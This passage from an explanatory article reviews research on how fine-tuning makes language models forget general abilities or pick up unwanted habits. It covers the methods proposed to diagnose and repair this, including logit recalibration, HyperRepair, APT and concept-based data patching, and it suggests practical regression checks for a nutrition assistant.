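Some losses were harder to reverse. On nine Greek tests of general ability, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 61.2 to 53.9 percent. Adding examples of properly finished answers, about 2 percent of the training mix, raised it to 58.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the recovered part of the loss to answer format. But these tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and don't require it to write a reply, so missing answer lines can't be the direct cause.

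Their conclusion that almost nothing was forgotten also depends on averages. The repaired gpt-oss gained an average of one point across five English tests, but that combines a gain of 11 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, with a loss of 5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two NVIDIA models lost 9 and 6 points on MMLU, and only Qwen stayed close to its original score. Some models do seem to have lost knowledge, or access to it.

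The Greek experiments also help explain the nutrition models' switch to English. A Qwen model that had learned to reason only in Greek ignored an instruction to reason in English on all 1,000 Greek questions. It still reasoned in English about English questions, so it hadn't lost the language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained a version on the same problems and reasoning in both languages, and it followed the instruction 45 percent of the time. The paired examples served as near misses, showing when to use each language. But the two NVIDIA models received the same training and never followed the instruction.

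### Telling a lost ability from a changed habit

If a model has only changed its habits, a simple adjustment to its output might undo the damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an earlier model and a version with further training, and most of the later versions were worse at predicting ordinary web text. The adjustment changes the probability of each token $v$ after the text $x$ to

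$$p(v\mid x) \propto e^{\,z_v(x)/T+b_v}$$

where $z_v(x)$ is the token's logit and $b_v$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for that token. The temperature $T$ is a single number that makes all the predictions more or less confident. Almost any model improves a little when someone fits such an adjustment to it. Yang therefore adjusted both models in each pair and counted only the extra improvement in the later one.

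The adjustment recovered at most 36 percent of the loss, in an instruction-following version of OLMo 2. Without the temperature, it never recovered more than 10 percent. It recovered only about 1 percent in models trained further on maths, which had lost the most. The worst of these typically assigned the correct next token less than half the probability that the original model did.

Even the 36 percent may not reflect habit, because the same kind of adjustment recovered 29 percent of the loss when Yang damaged a small simulated model by adding random noise to its weights. Poorer prediction of web text also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost ability, since training it to answer questions makes other kinds of text less probable.

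A more flexible correction can do better. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small side network that adjusts the model's internal state just before it predicts a token. A gate strengthens the correction for general questions and weakens it for questions in the fine-tuned subject. Another network, the generator, produces the side network based on how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on 150 general prompts. In the main test, on six models fine-tuned in subjects that the generator had not been trained on, average general scores reached 93.4 percent of the original models' level, and the fine-tuned models kept 99.5 percent of their scores in their own subjects.

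The side network has only about 10 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion in the main model, so it can't hold much general knowledge. Most of the knowledge behind the final scores must still be in the fine-tuned model. But the side network was trained on labelled general questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer that kind of test.

A product team can start with a simpler check, which is to read a sample of the failures and count the replies that are right but in the wrong form. It can then put the same questions to the old and new models in another format, without the product's usual prompt. If the new model does as well as the old one on this test, it still has the ability. If it does worse, the team can retrain it with a few examples of the missing behaviour, keeping the test questions out of the training set. A quick recovery across many subjects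 suggests the problem was a habit rather than lost knowledge, because a few examples can't teach that much. For Qwen3-8B, the team would first try "Hello, world!" without the nutrition prompt, and then retrain with some non-food messages mixed in with the meals.

When a user asks an ordinary question and gets a carbohydrate count, the team needs to know whether the model has lost knowledge or only picked up a habit. Training on a few near-miss examples may correct a habit, but lost knowledge calls for replaying earlier training data or returning to the old weights.

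### Training on failures while protecting the rest

Two methods apply these ideas to a model's own failures. In *APT*, Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025) start with a model already trained in several subjects and have it answer questions from its training set. A second model grades the answers from 1 to 5, and anything below 4 counts as a bad case. For each group of bad cases on a topic, the software finds an equal number of similar questions in public datasets. Training then combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct answer with DPO, in which the model's own answer is the rejected reply. The process repeats for several rounds.

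The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same kinds of questions. "General" is the average score on seven tests of general ability.

| Model and subject | Subject score: before | Fine-tuning | APT | General: before | Fine-tuning | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 34.1 | 32.6 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, coding | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 59.3 |
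| Llama 2 7B, instructions | 19.1 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 58.2 | 58.9 | 61.8 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 43.7 | 44.6 | 49.7 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions | 30.0 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

APT did better in every subject, probably in part because of the rejected replies, which also helped in the experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues. The extra rounds don't explain the whole difference, because Llama's maths score had already reached 38.1 after one round.

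The similar questions helped somewhat. In the one-round tests, Llama scored 36.3 in maths after training on the bad cases alone and 38.1 after training on both the bad cases and similar questions. Using two or three times as many similar questions gave lower scores. Similar questions are less precise than near misses, because they share a topic with the failure but don't necessarily show where the correction stops applying.

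General ability held up under APT, but it held up almost as well under ordinary fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence that APT protects it. The general average also excludes instruction following, so it doesn't show the loss there. A Llama model trained on general instructions and maths problems scored 34.3 on the instruction-following test. The mixed training that came before APT left Llama at 19.1, and APT raised the score only to 25.0.

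In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a failed test question like a bug in a program. They extract concepts, the relations between them and chains of reasoning from textbooks and similar documents in 16 disciplines. The training examples come from the concepts and relations, and the test questions come from the chains, so when a model fails a question, the software can trace which concepts were involved. It then writes examples that contrast two concepts if the model confused them, or worked solutions if the model got the concepts right but combined them wrongly.

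These patches go into the next training set along with replay, which consists of earlier examples on material the model has already mastered. Pan and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and every round of repair improved every model. After one round, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged higher than GPT-5.4 across the 16 disciplines. Pan and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, were "fully preserved".

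The gains are hard to interpret if the questions that guided the repairs also measured the improvement. The patches don't copy the questions but target the same concepts and chains of reasoning, so new questions on other parts of the textbooks would test generalisation better.

MMLU and C-Eval have a different weakness as checks for damage. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, many of which the training data also covers, so new knowledge could hide the loss of old knowledge. Neither would show that a model had stopped replying in the user's language or had started treating other messages as meal descriptions. A nutrition assistant's regression set would need greetings, meal descriptions in Spanish, and questions about food that don't ask for an estimate to catch these failures.
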